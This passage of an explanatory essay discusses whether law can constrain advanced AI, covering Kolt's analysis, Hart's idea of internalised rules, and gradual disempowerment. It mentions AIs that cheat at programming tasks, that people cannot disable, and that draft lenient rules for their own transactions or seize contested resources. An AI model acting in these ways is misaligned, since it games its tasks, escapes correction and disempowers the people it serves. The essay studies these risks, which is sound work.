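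Punishment may do little to control such agents. Kolt expects developers to resist building in penalties that would cost them money. People may also be unable to disable an AI that is more capable than they are, and its motives may be so unlike theirs that threats don't work. Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct, not only as threats. An AI with this attitude would obey even when nobody was watching. He thinks it is an open question whether anyone can build one.

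That question also came up in a debate about who will own things after superintelligence. The essay *On owning galaxies* blames a lack of imagination for the belief that property rights would survive. One commenter replied that developers already train models to follow a written specification, and that money and government could continue in some form if the specification kept requiring models to obey national law and they did so. Another objected that models that cheat at programming tasks have not really absorbed their specifications.

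An AI's obedience to the law might not protect people if the AI also helped to write the law. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient rules for its own cryptocurrency transactions. AIs could also change rules faster than people could learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet. Courts and contracts would still exist, but people would lose much of their ability to use them, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

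AIs may also have less use for the rule of law than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract from the University of Oxford, describes the rule of law as a social technology for creatures who forget things, have favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. General rules help people work around these limits, so an agent without those limits has less reason to value such rules.

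Better memory and judgment would not stop two AIs from wanting the same power station. They would still need some way to decide who gets it, unless one could simply take it. They could bargain over each dispute, or follow rules too long for any person to read. People would still need rules that are short, public and known in advance, and a much stronger AI would have little reason of its own to provide them.
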